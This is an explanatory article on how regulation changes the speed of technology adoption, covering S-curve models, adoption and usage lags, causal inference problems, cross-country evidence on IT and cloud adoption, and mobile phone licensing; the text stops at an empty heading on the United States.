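# How Regulation Changes the Speed of Technology Adoption: The Evidence and What It Implies for AI Rules

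## How the speed of adoption is measured and how rules can change it

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology among the people, firms or countries that could use it. It often takes decades, and its speed varies widely from place to place. Since the 1950s, economists have looked for the reasons in the profit from switching, the price of equipment, the skills of users and the flow of information. Regulation can also affect when a technology arrives and how many people end up using it. A government may require a safety review before a product goes on sale, limit the number of licences to offer a service, ban certain uses or require everyone to follow one technical standard.

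*Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a polarised European debate over whether rules help or hinder new technology. Critics point to the costs that rules impose on firms, especially small ones, while defenders say rules create markets and build trust in new products. People disagree partly because "slowing a technology down" can mean several things. A rule may delay adoption by a few years with no lasting effect, permanently reduce the number of people who use the technology, or drive its makers abroad while people at home use it as much as before.

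### The S-shaped curve

The standard way of describing diffusion comes from American agriculture. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, set out to explain why farmers in some states planted the new hybrid seed so much earlier than farmers in others. In Iowa the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed rose from 6 per cent in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940. Georgia had barely begun by 1948. Yet the path had the same shape almost everywhere, slow at first, then steep, then slow again as it neared its final level. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the data of 31 states:

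P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share of acreage under hybrid seed in year t, and K is the ceiling at which the curve flattens. The growth rate b determines how steeply the curve climbs, and a sets its position in time, with the midpoint at t = −a/b. At any moment, P increases by b × P × (K − P)/K per year, so growth depends on both how much acreage has already switched to hybrid seed and how much has yet to switch before reaching the ceiling.

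Because a logistic curve has no beginning, Griliches dated the start of adoption in each state to the year in which farmers reached 10 per cent of the ceiling. Iowa started in 1936, with a growth rate of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100 per cent, while Georgia started in 1948, with a growth rate of 0.50 and a ceiling of 80 per cent. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, converted the growth rate into years. The climb from 12 to 88 per cent takes four years at a rate of 1 and eight years at a rate of 0.5.

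The ceiling, K, is the least certain of the three numbers. Griliches estimated it by eye, trying different values on logistic graph paper until the points lay roughly on a straight line. He later cautioned that it would change with better hybrids or a better market for corn. Claims that a rule has permanently lowered adoption are claims about this ceiling.

Griliches also separated the availability of a technology from its acceptance. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each area, and farmers in the South had no satisfactory ones before the mid-1940s, so it made little sense to blame them for being slow. Seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the most profit. The Southeast got hybrids late partly because its public experiment stations had contributed little, and partly because private seed companies faced obstacles there. A late start may therefore reflect what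 suppliers chose or were free to do, even when users were not reluctant.

The survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* sets out two main explanations for the S-shaped adoption curve. In "epidemic" models, people adopt a technology once they have learned about it, mostly from those who already use it. In "probit" models, firms adopt at different times because some gain from the technology early and others only when it has become cheaper or better. If adoption depends mainly on information, a rule that holds back the first users also deprives everyone else of their experience. If it depends mainly on differences in gains, a rule that adds to the cost mainly excludes the users with least to gain, who may stay out for as long as the cost remains.

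### Intensity of use, and lags in years

A count of adopters leaves out how much each of them uses the technology. Comin and Mestieri (2014) point out in *Technology Diffusion* that a company counts as an adopter whether one employee has access or all of them do. Similarly, card payments per head depend on the share of people who hold a card and the number of payments each holder makes, but a traditional diffusion curve shows only the share of cardholders. Because data on individual firms are scarce, cross-country studies mostly use totals, such as kilowatt-hours per person or telephone lines relative to GDP. In these studies, intensity of use means how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, usually relative to the leading countries.

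The logistic curve copes badly with such data. In a test that Comin and Mestieri report, covering 3,921 pairs of a technology and a country, it gave a poor fit in 53 per cent of cases. In about half of these failures the ceiling simply kept rising. Their alternative is a single bent curve for each technology, with the same bend in every country, which slides right or down from one country to the next. In the working-paper version of the chapter (2013) its basic form is:

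y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the output that a country produces with the technology, τ is the year of invention and D is the number of years the technology took to reach the country. A larger D moves the curve to the right. A lower β₁ moves it down, which means less intense use at every date.

D, the adoption lag, is roughly the time between a technology's invention, or its first use anywhere, and its first use in a given country. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, define it more exactly as the age of the best vintage in use. If the most modern tractors on a country's farms are of a type that first appeared eight years ago, the lag is eight years. Comin and Mestieri list several possible influences on intensity, including interest groups that use the political system to limit a technology, a shortage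 of roads or other complements, and poor access to credit. They take no position on which matters most, so low intensity alone is not evidence about a country's rules.

Another measure, the usage lag, converts intensity into years. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, take a country's use of a technology per head in a given year and look up when the United States last had the same level. Uruguay's electricity production per head in 1990 matched that of the United States in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. For personal computers in Spain in 2002, the lag was 13 years. The unit is the same for every technology, and the method requires a long run of data only for the United States. But a usage lag in a single year mixes late arrival with low intensity. The distinction matters because adoption lags have narrowed over the past two centuries while gaps in intensity have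 widened, though Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, find signs of convergence for technologies that appeared after 2000.

### Delay, slower spread and a lasting gap

A rule can change any part of the logistic curve. It can delay the whole curve, so that adoption starts later but eventually reaches the same level. It can flatten the curve, so that adoption starts on time but spreads more slowly. Or it can lower the ceiling, which leaves a lasting gap between actual use and what use would have been without the rule.

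For example, suppose everyone in a leading country eventually adopts a technology and the growth rate is 0.5 a year, as it was for hybrid corn in Georgia. A second country follows the same curve three years later. The gap between them peaks at about 36 percentage points a year and a half after the leader's midpoint, when 68 per cent have adopted in the leading country and 32 per cent in the second. Ten years after the leader's midpoint, the gap is about 2 points. Over the whole course of diffusion, the second country loses three years of use per eventual user, and nearly all of that loss has occurred by the ten-year mark.

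Now suppose that the second country starts on time and grows at the same rate, but a rule caps its adoption at 80 per cent. When the leader reaches its midpoint, the gap is 10 points. It then widens to 20 points and never closes.

| Change in the second country | Gap at the leader's midpoint | Ten years later | Twenty years later | Use lost per eventual user in the leading country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
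| Three-year delay | 32 points | 2 points | 0 | 3 years in all |
| Half the growth rate, same starting date | 25 points | 19 points | 2 points | 4.4 years in all |
| Ceiling of 80% | 10 points | 20 points | 20 points | 3 years by year 15, and rising |

A study's findings can therefore depend on the year it examines. A researcher who compares the countries at the leader's midpoint will find the delay three times as damaging as the lower ceiling. Ten years later, the gap caused by the delay has almost vanished, while slower spread and the lower ceiling produce nearly equal gaps (19 and 20 points), although only the gap from slower spread is closing. Adoption levels in a single year cannot distinguish these two effects. Tracking the usage lag over time works better, because a pure delay keeps the lag at three years, whereas under the 80 per cent ceiling it grows from about seven years at the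 ten-year mark to 17 at the twenty-year mark.

This deliberately crude example values every year of use equally and leaves out any harm the rule prevented. Late starters may also grow faster than the leader did, which would bring the loss below three years. Economists have modelled this pattern, known as catch-up, for mobile phones. A ceiling lasts only as long as its cause. If the government lifts the rule after a decade and use then recovers fully, the ceiling will have been a long delay for the people it kept out, rather than a lasting gap.

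### Where the producers are

All these measures cover the use of a technology, not its origin, which for most countries is abroad. Comin and Mestieri note that research and development is concentrated in a few countries, while most companies in most places are trying to acquire better technologies that already exist. Loss of producers, meaning that firms, researchers or investment move away, is therefore a separate outcome that can occur without any change in use at home.

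In European telecoms, by contrast, a rule brought a gain. The EU mandated the GSM standard for mobile phones, which Nokia and Ericsson had helped to develop, while the United States let several standards compete. Meyers and de Streel link the two companies' rise to world leadership in network equipment in the 1990s to that mandate. This is a single case, and we can't observe what would have happened in Europe without the mandate. Meyers and de Streel also note that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, helped to protect Europeans' rights but did not produce the thriving privacy technology industry that lawmakers had hoped for. They find that in digital markets Europe has often exported its rules without gaining globally competitive firms.

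A stronger claim is that strict rules drive innovators out. King's College London's *Regulation and Innovation* asserts that innovative companies move to where things go faster, such as the United States, Singapore or Estonia. The growth figures it gives alongside this claim, for the United States and British Columbia, cover whole economies and do not measure company relocation. Showing a loss of producers requires data on where firms, laboratories and investment are located, which an adoption curve does not provide.

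### Kinds of rule and how they act

Rules affect adoption mainly through cost, waiting time, uncertainty, competition and trust. Most research on these channels concerns innovation, meaning whether firms develop new products, and applying it to the spread of existing products takes some inference. The effects can also be positive or negative. In *Taxonomy of Regulatory Types and Their Impacts on Innovation*, a review for the British government, McEntaggart, Etienne and colleagues (2020) conclude that knowing the mechanism through which a rule acts is not enough to predict whether innovation will rise or fall.

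Premarket approval forbids the sale of a product until a regulator has judged it acceptable. The wait shifts the adoption curve to the right. Somebody must also pay for the tests, and much of that cost is the same for a small market as for a large one. If firms enter the most profitable markets first, as the seed companies did, a small country with its own approval procedure should therefore expect later launches and sometimes none. A firm may not know whether its product will comply or how long compliance will take, a problem that the abstract of a 2011 review of American regulation calls compliance uncertainty. But approval may speed adoption through trust, since buyers who cannot judge a product's safety for themselves may buy it sooner once a regulator has judged it.

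An entry licence is the permission a firm needs to offer a service, and governments often limit how many they issue. These limits reduce competition, so the few licensed firms can keep prices high. High prices slow adoption and, if licences stay scarce, may exclude poorer users indefinitely. McEntaggart and colleagues find that easier entry generally favours innovation but also reduces the profits that established firms use to fund research.

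Limits on use restrict who may use a technology, where, or for what purpose. They most directly affect the ceiling on adoption, because they rule some uses out. Many are less strict. Data protection rules, for example, leave most uses legal but raise business costs and exposure to liability claims. According to McEntaggart and colleagues, they can also make consumers more confident in new products, so the net effect could be to increase or reduce use.

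Technical standards fix how products must work or connect. According to the Innovation Research Caucus's *Standards and Innovation* (2025), they reduce uncertainty, help products work together and create economies of scale, but can also lock an industry into one line of technology. The first three effects should steepen the adoption curve for current products, while lock-in may slow the adoption of their successors.

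A mandate requires firms or people to use a technology, or to reach a target they cannot meet without it. It makes staying with the old technology costly or illegal, so it can raise both the growth rate and the ceiling of adoption. Meyers and de Streel add the condition that firms must have a realistic path to the alternative. Without one, the rule only raises the cost of existing business.

Rules of the same type can have different effects. ITIF's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States* (2011), the full text of the American review, distinguishes a rule's stringency from its flexibility, the number of ways firms may comply. Stricter rules require more radical changes and raise the risk of failed products, while flexibility generally helps. The review also describes policy uncertainty, which can lead a firm that expects a law to hold back before parliament has voted.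 Costs at the start can affect more than the firms that pay them, because adoption by some users makes later adoption by a broader group easier, as Stokey (2021) explains in *Technology Diffusion*.

### Why cause is hard to establish

When countries with strict rules adopt a technology later than countries with lax ones, the rules may be responsible, but so may whatever led the countries to choose those rules. A country whose people and politicians are wary of a technology will probably regulate it strictly, and would have adopted it late in any case. Incumbents can also cause both strict rules and late adoption. Comin and Mestieri review evidence that producers of an old technology lobby for barriers to a new one when it competes closely with theirs, and such producers might slow its spread in other ways too. The comparison can also be biased in favour of regulation, because if a government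 regulates a technology only once it is widespread, strict rules will go together with heavy use.

Economists use the term policy endogeneity when states make policy in response to their own economic and political conditions. *Unnatural Experiments?*, a study of American states, starts from the point that if this happens, researchers may have to account for those conditions before they can isolate the policy's effect. *Can Policy Changes Be Treated as Natural Experiments?* examines the problem in state taxes on cigarettes and beer, using the timing of legislative elections to pick out tax changes that had less to do with demand. For both products, the resulting estimates of how buyers respond differ sizably from the conventional ones.

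Researchers look for a natural experiment, a rule change that affects some places or products and not others for reasons unrelated to how adoption was going. They usually analyse it with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose one province begins to require a licence for delivery drones and its neighbour does not. The share of firms using drones rises from 20 to 30 per cent in the first province and from 25 to 45 per cent in the neighbour. Comparing only the final levels would overstate the licence's effect, because the neighbour started ahead. Looking only at the licensing province would suggest that the rule did no harm, because adoption rose there. Difference-in-differences subtracts the neighbour's 20-point rise from the licensing province's 10-point rise, giving an estimated effect of minus 10 percentage points.

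That answer depends on the assumption that, without the rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) calls this the parallel or common trends assumption. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) develops a formal way to use differences in trend from those earlier years to judge the difference that appears when the rule is introduced.

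Adoption data fit the parallel-trends assumption poorly because the slope of an S-curve changes over time. If the later of the two countries on the same curve three years apart introduces a rule that has no effect, the method can still find one. Over the three years up to the leader's midpoint, the leader gains about 32 points and the follower about 14, so the method would estimate that the rule reduced adoption by 18 points. If the comparison starts three years after the midpoint instead, the gains are reversed, and the same rule appears to have raised adoption by 18 points. Griliches's transformation avoids this problem because the logarithm of P/(K − P) rises by b every year wherever a country is on the curve, so countries with equal growth rates have parallel trends. However, it requires a value for K, the ceiling, which nobody knows early in a technology's life.

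The rule can also affect adoption in the comparison group. If drone companies move to the neighbouring province to avoid the licence, adoption there may rise, and the method will then overstate how much the rule reduced drone use in the licensing province.

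## Cross-country statistics on regulation and adoption

Economists have records of when countries adopted many important technologies and how heavily they used them, some going back to the eighteenth century. They can use these records to tell whether countries fall behind mainly because they adopt a technology late or because they use it too little. Linking either problem to regulation is harder, because no index of regulatory strictness covers two centuries of law, and the indices for recent decades measure only some kinds of rules.

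### Late arrival and low use

The broadest recent estimates come from Fink and colleagues at the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and related rights. They applied Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, from the spinning machines of 1779 to the 4G mobile networks of 2009. By their summary figures, the average adoption lag fell from about 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000, while developing economies use technologies at 53 per cent of the intensity of advanced ones. A selection of their estimates shows how differently the two measures have moved:

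| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use (advanced economies = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 43 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44 |
| 4G network coverage | 2009 | 2 years | 135 |

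The internet reached the average country about eight times as fast as the telephone had, but intensity of use still averaged less than half the advanced level. For most technologies, low use is now a larger problem than late arrival. A country whose use stays at 53 per cent of the advanced level loses as much use in about 21 years as it would from a ten-year delay, and the loss continues after that. A rule that holds down use therefore adds to the part of the gap that has persisted, whereas a rule that only postpones arrival adds to the part that has shrunk over time.

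The headline numbers are rough. Only two of the technologies, 3G and 4G, date from after 2000, and their average lags are seven and two years rather than 15. The 53 per cent figure averages all 1,275 usable estimates, and the 347 for the advanced economies themselves raise it. One regression in the same paper gives 44 per cent for developing economies.

The high figure for 4G also needs care because, like the figures for 2G and 3G, it counts people who live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. These three are the only technologies in the sample invented after 1990, so the recent convergence in intensity that Fink and colleagues report comes entirely from them. That convergence may show only that operators in poorer countries have built networks.

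Fink and colleagues mention regulation as one influence on diffusion but do not measure it. Their analysis of adoption lags still suggests a rough limit on how much a country's general regulatory climate could explain. Differences between countries that affect all technologies alike account for 28 per cent of the variation in lags, or 14 per cent after allowing for differences between technologies. That share also includes the effects of income, schooling and geography. The effect of a rule aimed at one technology, such as a licence for phone companies, would instead be part of the variation that neither the country nor the technology explains, which also includes estimation error.

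### Political barriers and older rivals

Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, tried to measure how much producers of an old technology slow the adoption of a new one by lobbying against it. They had no data on lobbying or the rules it produced, so they looked for a pattern they expected lobbying to leave in the adoption figures for 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries between 1788 and 2001.

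They began with a simple model. A new technology is d times as productive as the old one. Equipment for either costs a to make at first, and the government can add a regulatory cost τ to the new equipment. Even if it does, buyers will choose the new technology as long as

d × (a / (a + τ))^α ≥ 1

where α, a number between 0 and 1, describes how output rises with the amount of equipment. Suppose that regulation doubles the cost of the new equipment and α is 0.5. The new technology then wins if it is at least 1.41 times as productive as the old one, and its rivals would waste their money by lobbying. If its advantage is smaller, they can gain by paying politicians for protection. They will succeed if their extra profits exceed what the politicians stand to lose, through the courts or at the next election.

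Lobbying should therefore matter only when the new technology has a close rival and the country's institutions make protection easy to obtain. Comin and Hobijn used the historical literature to decide which technologies had a close rival. They counted the telegraph as a close rival to the telephone, because the telephone was less than three times as fast for common tasks. The telegraph itself had no close rival, since it had cut the time needed to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes. Rail freight had a close rival only in countries with canals.

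They measured institutions by whether the regime was military, how democratic it was, how freely the legislature could act and how well the courts worked. They estimated how much more these factors affected technologies with a rival than those without one, holding income, schooling and electricity production constant. The comparison resembles difference-in-differences, with two groups of technologies in place of two periods. Bad roads or a poor business climate do not affect the result if they slow every technology in a country equally.

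Military rule had the largest effect. With institutions measured five years earlier, its coefficient is −1.19 on a logarithmic scale, which means about 70 per cent less use of technologies with a rival, relative to those without one. If military rule made no difference to technologies without a rival, a country that would otherwise have had 100 telephones per thousand people would have had about 30. Allowing for the similarity of successive observations from the same country changes the coefficient to −0.45, which would leave 64 telephones. The shortfall is then only about half as large, though Comin and Hobijn call the two sets of estimates quite similar. Each extra point on a ten-point democracy scale goes with 7 to 14 per cent more use of technologies with a rival, again relative to the others.

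The estimates for military rule rest on few cases, since only about 2 per cent of the observations come from military regimes. When Comin and Hobijn use only changes within countries over time, they can no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They also find that technologies with rivals spread more slowly where the legislature has more freedom to act, by about 30 per cent for each step on a four-level scale. This less familiar result holds up when they use only changes within countries. A strong parliament is well placed to pass protective rules, even though people usually consider it a mark of good government.

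Japan had caught up with France in telephones per head just before the military took control of the government in 1932. The new regime restricted foreign investment, partly because domestic producers lobbied for it, and limited output in a list of major industries. In cotton spinning, the limits were tighter for new machines than for old ones. The telephone gap with France reopened and did not close again until 1960. In nineteenth-century China, where boat owners and officials profited from river and canal transport, opponents of the railways blocked permits and blew up bridges. China had 829 kilometres of track in 1899, a length that Japan had reached ten years earlier and Spain 45 years earlier.

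Both stories have other possible explanations. The Japanese one spans a world war. And the technologies with rivals include cars, radios, televisions and telephones, which a military government might hold back simply because it wants the materials for its army.

The statistics also cannot show whether such barriers cause a delay or a lasting gap. Comin and Hobijn assume in their model that the new technology eventually becomes cheap enough to overcome any barrier. They also drop each technology from the data once its levels across countries have settled or a newer technology has begun to displace it, so the data would not show a gap that persisted after that point. The best evidence for delay again comes from Japan, where telephones, cars and planes began to spread very quickly after the post-war government relaxed its controls.

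### Market rules and the spread of computers

In the 1990s productivity growth accelerated in the United States and a few other countries but slowed across much of Europe. Many economists attributed the difference to computers, which raised the question of why some countries had bought so many more of them. By then researchers could measure at least some kinds of regulation instead of inferring barriers from the type of regime.

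Gust and Marquez (2002) compared 13 industrial countries between 1992 and 1999 in the US Federal Reserve paper *International Comparisons of Productivity Growth*. They found that burdensome regulation, especially of labour, had held back the adoption of information technology (IT) and slowed productivity growth. They argue that a firm buying new equipment may need workers with different skills. If it has to replace employees to get them, a tax on dismissals adds to the cost of the equipment, so the firm waits longer to buy it. This argument holds only if the technology favours skilled workers and the firm gets those skills by replacing staff. A firm that can retrain its existing staff would avoid much of the cost.

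In *Regulation, Competition and Productivity Convergence*, Conway and colleagues (2006) at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, studied rules that restrict competition, excluding labour law. They related each country's productivity to its distance from the leading country, the strictness of its regulation, and a term combining the two, which they used to test whether strict rules slow catch-up. They found that best practice spread more slowly to countries with restrictive regulation. A separate regression linked the same kind of regulation to lower adoption of information and communications technology. Multinational companies were also less likely to locate in countries with restrictive rules. This is one of the few cross-country findings about where firms locate rather than which technologies people within a country use.

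Neither result measures how much a given rule reduces adoption. *Productivity Growth* (Kent and Simon, 2007), a paper from Australia's central bank, estimates an effect on productivity instead. It uses an OECD index that averages the scores of seven energy and service industries, on a scale from 0 for the least restrictive rules to 6 for the most. Rules for power or transport companies can matter even for office computers, because they affect the price and quality of what other businesses buy. *Upstream Product Market Regulations, ICT, R&D and Productivity* (Cette, Lopez and Mairesse, 2013) treats IT investment and research spending as the two main channels through which such "upstream" rules might affect productivity.

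In 1993 the index stood at 2.2 in the United States and 5.3 in Italy. Across 14 countries, Kent and Simon found that a one-point reduction in the index over the preceding decade was associated with a rise of about 0.3 percentage points in annual productivity growth. If the faster growth lasted ten years, productivity would be about 3 per cent higher than otherwise.

However, productivity can rise without new technology. Kent and Simon point out that flexible markets may help firms reorganise whether or not they invest in computers, and that the fast and slow countries had begun to diverge in the early 1980s, well before the technology boom. In their fuller analysis, of 18 countries from 1974 to 2003, they found only tentative support for the idea that lighter regulation raises productivity growth, and the size and significance of the effects changed with the index of labour regulation. Individual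 countries also depart a long way from the average pattern. Ireland had the third most restrictive score of the 18 in 1993, but the fastest productivity growth over the following decade.

In a study for the European Commission, *Information and Communication Technologies, Market Rigidities and Growth*, Barrios and Burgelman (2007) examined investment in these technologies in EU countries, Japan and the United States from 1980 to 2004. They too found less investment where markets were more rigid, and gave labour rules a central role. But they also found that part of Europe's shortfall arose because American firms had started investing much earlier. Some EU countries had caught up with American levels of investment since the mid-1990s, though even there the benefits for growth were slow to appear. For these countries the investment gap looks more like a delay than a permanent loss, although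 firms that spend the same amount may not use the equipment equally well.

### Cloud computing and business software

National investment totals do not show how many firms use a technology. *Going digital* (Andrews, Nicoletti and Timiliotis, 2018) uses data on the share of firms using cloud computing and two kinds of business software in 25 industries across 24 European countries and Turkey. One kind of software connects a firm's internal processes, and the other manages its relations with customers. The study later appeared in a journal as *Digital technology diffusion* (Nicoletti, von Rueden and Andrews, 2020).

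Their method compares industries within each country. Bad management, for example, should do more harm in knowledge-intensive industries than elsewhere. Suppose that in a well-managed country 40 per cent of firms in knowledge-intensive industries use cloud computing, against 20 per cent in other industries. In a badly managed country the shares are 25 and 15 per cent. The difference between industries is 20 points in the first country and 10 in the second, so the estimated effect of management is 10 points. Anything that raises or lowers adoption equally in all industries, such as national income, cancels out. But the estimate also misses part of the effect of management, because it excludes the 5 points by which the other industries in the badly managed country lag behind.

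Andrews and colleagues calculate that bringing modern management practices in Greece up to Danish levels would raise cloud adoption in knowledge-intensive industries by 10 percentage points relative to other industries. Improving Slovakia's management schools to Belgium's standard would have about the same effect. Both calculations assume that the relationship is causal.

They also find that policy towards markets matters for adoption, especially rules that affect entry, competition and the movement of workers and capital to the firms that can use them best. The two influences reinforce each other, so better management raises adoption more where firms face stronger market incentives. No single number can therefore describe how deregulation would affect adoption, and removing a barrier to entry may achieve little where firms lack the skills to use the technology.

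Andrews and colleagues advise caution because the data were too limited to follow countries over time. They averaged 2010 to 2016 into a single figure for each industry in each country, so their results could reflect either a delay in adoption or a lasting gap.

The Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) also reports that restrictive regulation in the EU depresses digital adoption and firm growth. It blames digital-specific obligations and inconsistent national rules, among other things. But its measure of regulation includes restrictions on trade in services, and a finding about those does not show that obligations under digital laws have the same effect.

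### What the indices leave out

This problem affects nearly all of the research on recent decades. The usual indices of product market regulation measure things like who may enter an industry and who sets its prices, and indices of employment protection measure how hard it is to hire and dismiss people. Neither measures how long a medicine waits for approval or what tests a new aircraft must pass, so a country can score as lightly regulated and still have demanding safety regulators. In 1993 the United States shared the lowest score in Kent and Simon's sample, yet no company could sell a new drug there without Food and Drug Administration approval.

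Evidence that entry barriers slowed the spread of computers is only weak evidence about safety rules, because entry barriers affect adoption mainly through prices, while safety rules can also build trust. The evidence is more relevant when a safety rule is also an entry barrier, for example because only large companies can afford to comply.

Even an index that covers a single field of regulation combines rules with different effects. Laws against monopoly are a form of market regulation, but as Kent and Simon note, competition depends on them. For labor rules, the World Bank paper *Labor Policy and Digital Technology Use* builds new indices that separate restrictions on hours and hiring from dismissal procedures and severance costs. The two groups could affect technology adoption in opposite ways. A firm that finds dismissals expensive may delay a new system that requires different staff,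 while one that finds hiring expensive may buy machines instead of adding workers.

The samples are also small. With 13 or 18 countries, one or two unusual cases can change the result, and adding years of data helps less than it seems to because regulation tends to change slowly. The countries also differ in many ways besides their rules. In an earlier study of 25 technologies in 23 industrial countries, *Cross-Country Technology Adoption*, Comin and Hobijn (2003) found that the main influences on the speed of adoption were education, type of government, openness to trade and the use of earlier technologies. If countries with well-educated workers also tend to have lighter market regulation, and a study measures education badly, some of the effect of education will look like an effect of regulation. The Greek and Danish comparison suggests that management could distort the results in the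 same way. Researchers can control for only a few such factors in a sample of 13 countries.

SUERF's *Nothing spreads like technology*, a policy brief from a European forum for research on money and finance, draws on work by Baccianti, Labhard and Lehtimäki (2022). They found that better institutions usually go with a faster and wider spread of digital technologies. But the quality of a country's institutions is a broader measure than how much it regulates. A well-governed country may have many rules and apply them competently, so the finding is not a case for fewer rules.

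The 2025 version of the analysis also found some negative effects at high levels of governance. The best-governed countries may regulate new technology more carefully. They also tend to adopt early, which would put them nearer the flat top of the S-curve, where growth slows regardless of the rules. National averages cannot separate these explanations, so testing them requires data on a particular rule and the technology it applies to.

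## Mobile phone licences and telecom competition

Mobile telephony lets researchers study particular rules instead of a country's general regulatory climate. Mobile networks need radio frequencies, which governments allocate, so no company could open a network without a licence. Countries granted licences at very different dates and have counted subscribers ever since.

### Three decisions for governments

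In the 1960s, engineers worked out how to split an area into cells, each with its own antenna, so that many callers could share a small band of frequencies. Japan opened the first cellular network in 1979, and the United States followed in 1983. These networks used analogue signals, and the digital networks introduced from the early 1990s had three to six times their capacity.

Governments had to decide when to issue the first mobile licence, how many to issue, and whether to require a single technical standard. *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation* (Gruber and Verboven, 2001), the broadest study of these choices, covers 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. Of the 118 countries with analogue networks, 88 had a single operator and 105 had a single standard. Of the 87 with digital networks, 39 had a single operator and 79 had a single standard. Most governments at first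 treated mobile service as a sideline for the state telephone monopoly and a way to train national equipment makers, which helps explain why the world had seven analogue systems but only four digital ones.

Companies were keen to enter the mobile market. When Germany offered a second licence in 1989, all seven regional American telephone companies competed for it, along with others from the United States, Britain and France (Li and Lyons, 2011, *Market Structure, Regulation and the Speed of Mobile Network Penetration*).

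### How long a late licence matters

Gruber and Verboven wanted to know how quickly countries that licensed late caught up with those that licensed early. They began with the logistic curve in its logarithmic form:

z = ln(y / (y* − y)) = a + bt

Here y is the number of subscribers, y* the number who will eventually subscribe, and t the number of years since 1980. As in Griliches's curve, a sets a country's position and b its growth rate, so a higher a means a country is further along. They let each country have its own a, then tied its growth rate to it:

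b = b₀ − λa

The catch-up parameter is λ. If it is positive, countries that are behind grow faster. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

z = b₀t + a(1 − λt)

For countries that are alike in other respects, only the last term differs. It shrinks every year and vanishes when t = 1/λ, the date of convergence. The first estimate of λ was 0.029, which makes 1/λ 34.5 years and the date 2014. With income, the number of fixed telephone lines and the length of the waiting list for a line added, the estimate fell to 0.027 and the reported date moved to 2019, plus or minus ten years. (The rounded estimate gives 2017.) Letting λ vary with income gave convergence dates of around 2006 for high-income countries, 2008 for upper-middle-income countries and 2013 for the poorer groups.

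The delay most users would have noticed is shorter than these dates suggest, because the dates mark when the gap closes on a logarithmic scale. For example, under the first set of estimates, without the terms for competition and digital technology, 54 per cent of eventual users have a phone in 2000 in a country where a is −8, compared with 18 per cent where a is −12. By 2005 the shares are 90 and 75 per cent, and by 2010, four years before formal convergence, they are 99 and 98 per cent.

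The equation also assumes that all countries eventually converge, which may be wrong. Gruber and Verboven estimated a more flexible version in which some fraction of the difference between countries' starting levels (their values of z when their networks opened) could persist. The catch-up parameter rose to 0.046, which puts convergence around 2002, and 78 per cent of the starting difference persisted. Two countries that opened networks at the same starting level but in different years would therefore be equal by about 2002. A country that started with ten times as many subscribers per head as another would still be well ahead. For example, 60 per cent of its eventual users might have a phone when the other country had reached 20 per cent.

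On this evidence, a late first licence delayed adoption but did not cause a lasting gap. Most of the difference that persisted came from how widely people took up phones at the start. Late starters benefited from cheaper equipment, since the price of a handset fell from about $3,000 to $200 in the first ten years. Adoption also grew faster in countries with long waiting lists for fixed lines, presumably because a mobile phone was the quickest way to get any phone.

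A low starting level may itself result from regulation, for instance if the government gave the only licence to a monopoly that charged high prices. The model also could not have detected a permanently lower ceiling on adoption, because most countries were too early on the curve for the data to reveal one. Gruber and Verboven therefore fixed the ceiling in advance at 45 per cent of the population in every country, so in their model all countries end up at the same level whatever the other parameters are.

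### Subscriptions since the forecasts

That ceiling proved far too low. The World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in High Income Countries* records 123 subscriptions per 100 people in 2015, and the figure has kept rising. The World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Low Income Countries* is the source for the poorest countries, and its *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Lower Middle Income Countries* is the source for the group above them.

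| Subscriptions per 100 people | 1999 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 30.5 | 122.7 | 126.1 | 141.6 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 0.4 | 81.8 | 92.4 | 89.9 |
| Low-income countries | 0.07 | 52.7 | 52.3 | 69.3 |

The forecast of convergence in 2014 came roughly true when measured against a ceiling of 45, since even the low-income group had passed that level by 2015. But the rich countries' level had by then risen well above 45. Low-income countries had 43 per cent of the rich countries' level in 2015, 41 per cent in 2019 and 49 per cent in 2025.

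Subscriptions overstate the number of users, because some people have two. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, also estimates how many people aged ten and over own a phone. ITU's *Worldwide, four out of five people own a mobile phone* (2024) puts ownership above 95 per cent in high-income economies and at 56 per cent in low-income ones. ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) puts the low-income figure at 53 per cent.

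The usage lag measures a gap in adoption in years, which helps distinguish a pure delay from another pattern. According to the World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Low and Middle Income Countries*, the developing world as a whole had 8.8 subscriptions per 100 people in 2002 and 28.9 in 2006. High-income countries had reached those levels between six and a half and seven years earlier. The lag stayed about the same, as it would under a pure delay.

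In the low-income countries, by contrast, subscriptions barely changed between 2015 and 2019, going from about 53 per 100 people to 52. The 30 mostly rich countries that Li and Lyons studied had passed 50 in 2000, so the lag grew from about 15 years to 19, as it would if adoption had levelled off at a lower ceiling. Growth then resumed, so the ceiling may have been temporary.

This should not be blamed on late licences, because the countries now classed as low-income are those that have stayed poor, and many of their people may be unable to afford a phone under any licensing policy. The forecasts also assumed that other influences were equal, including income in the fuller versions, so group averages cannot test them properly.

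### The price of a late start in the United States

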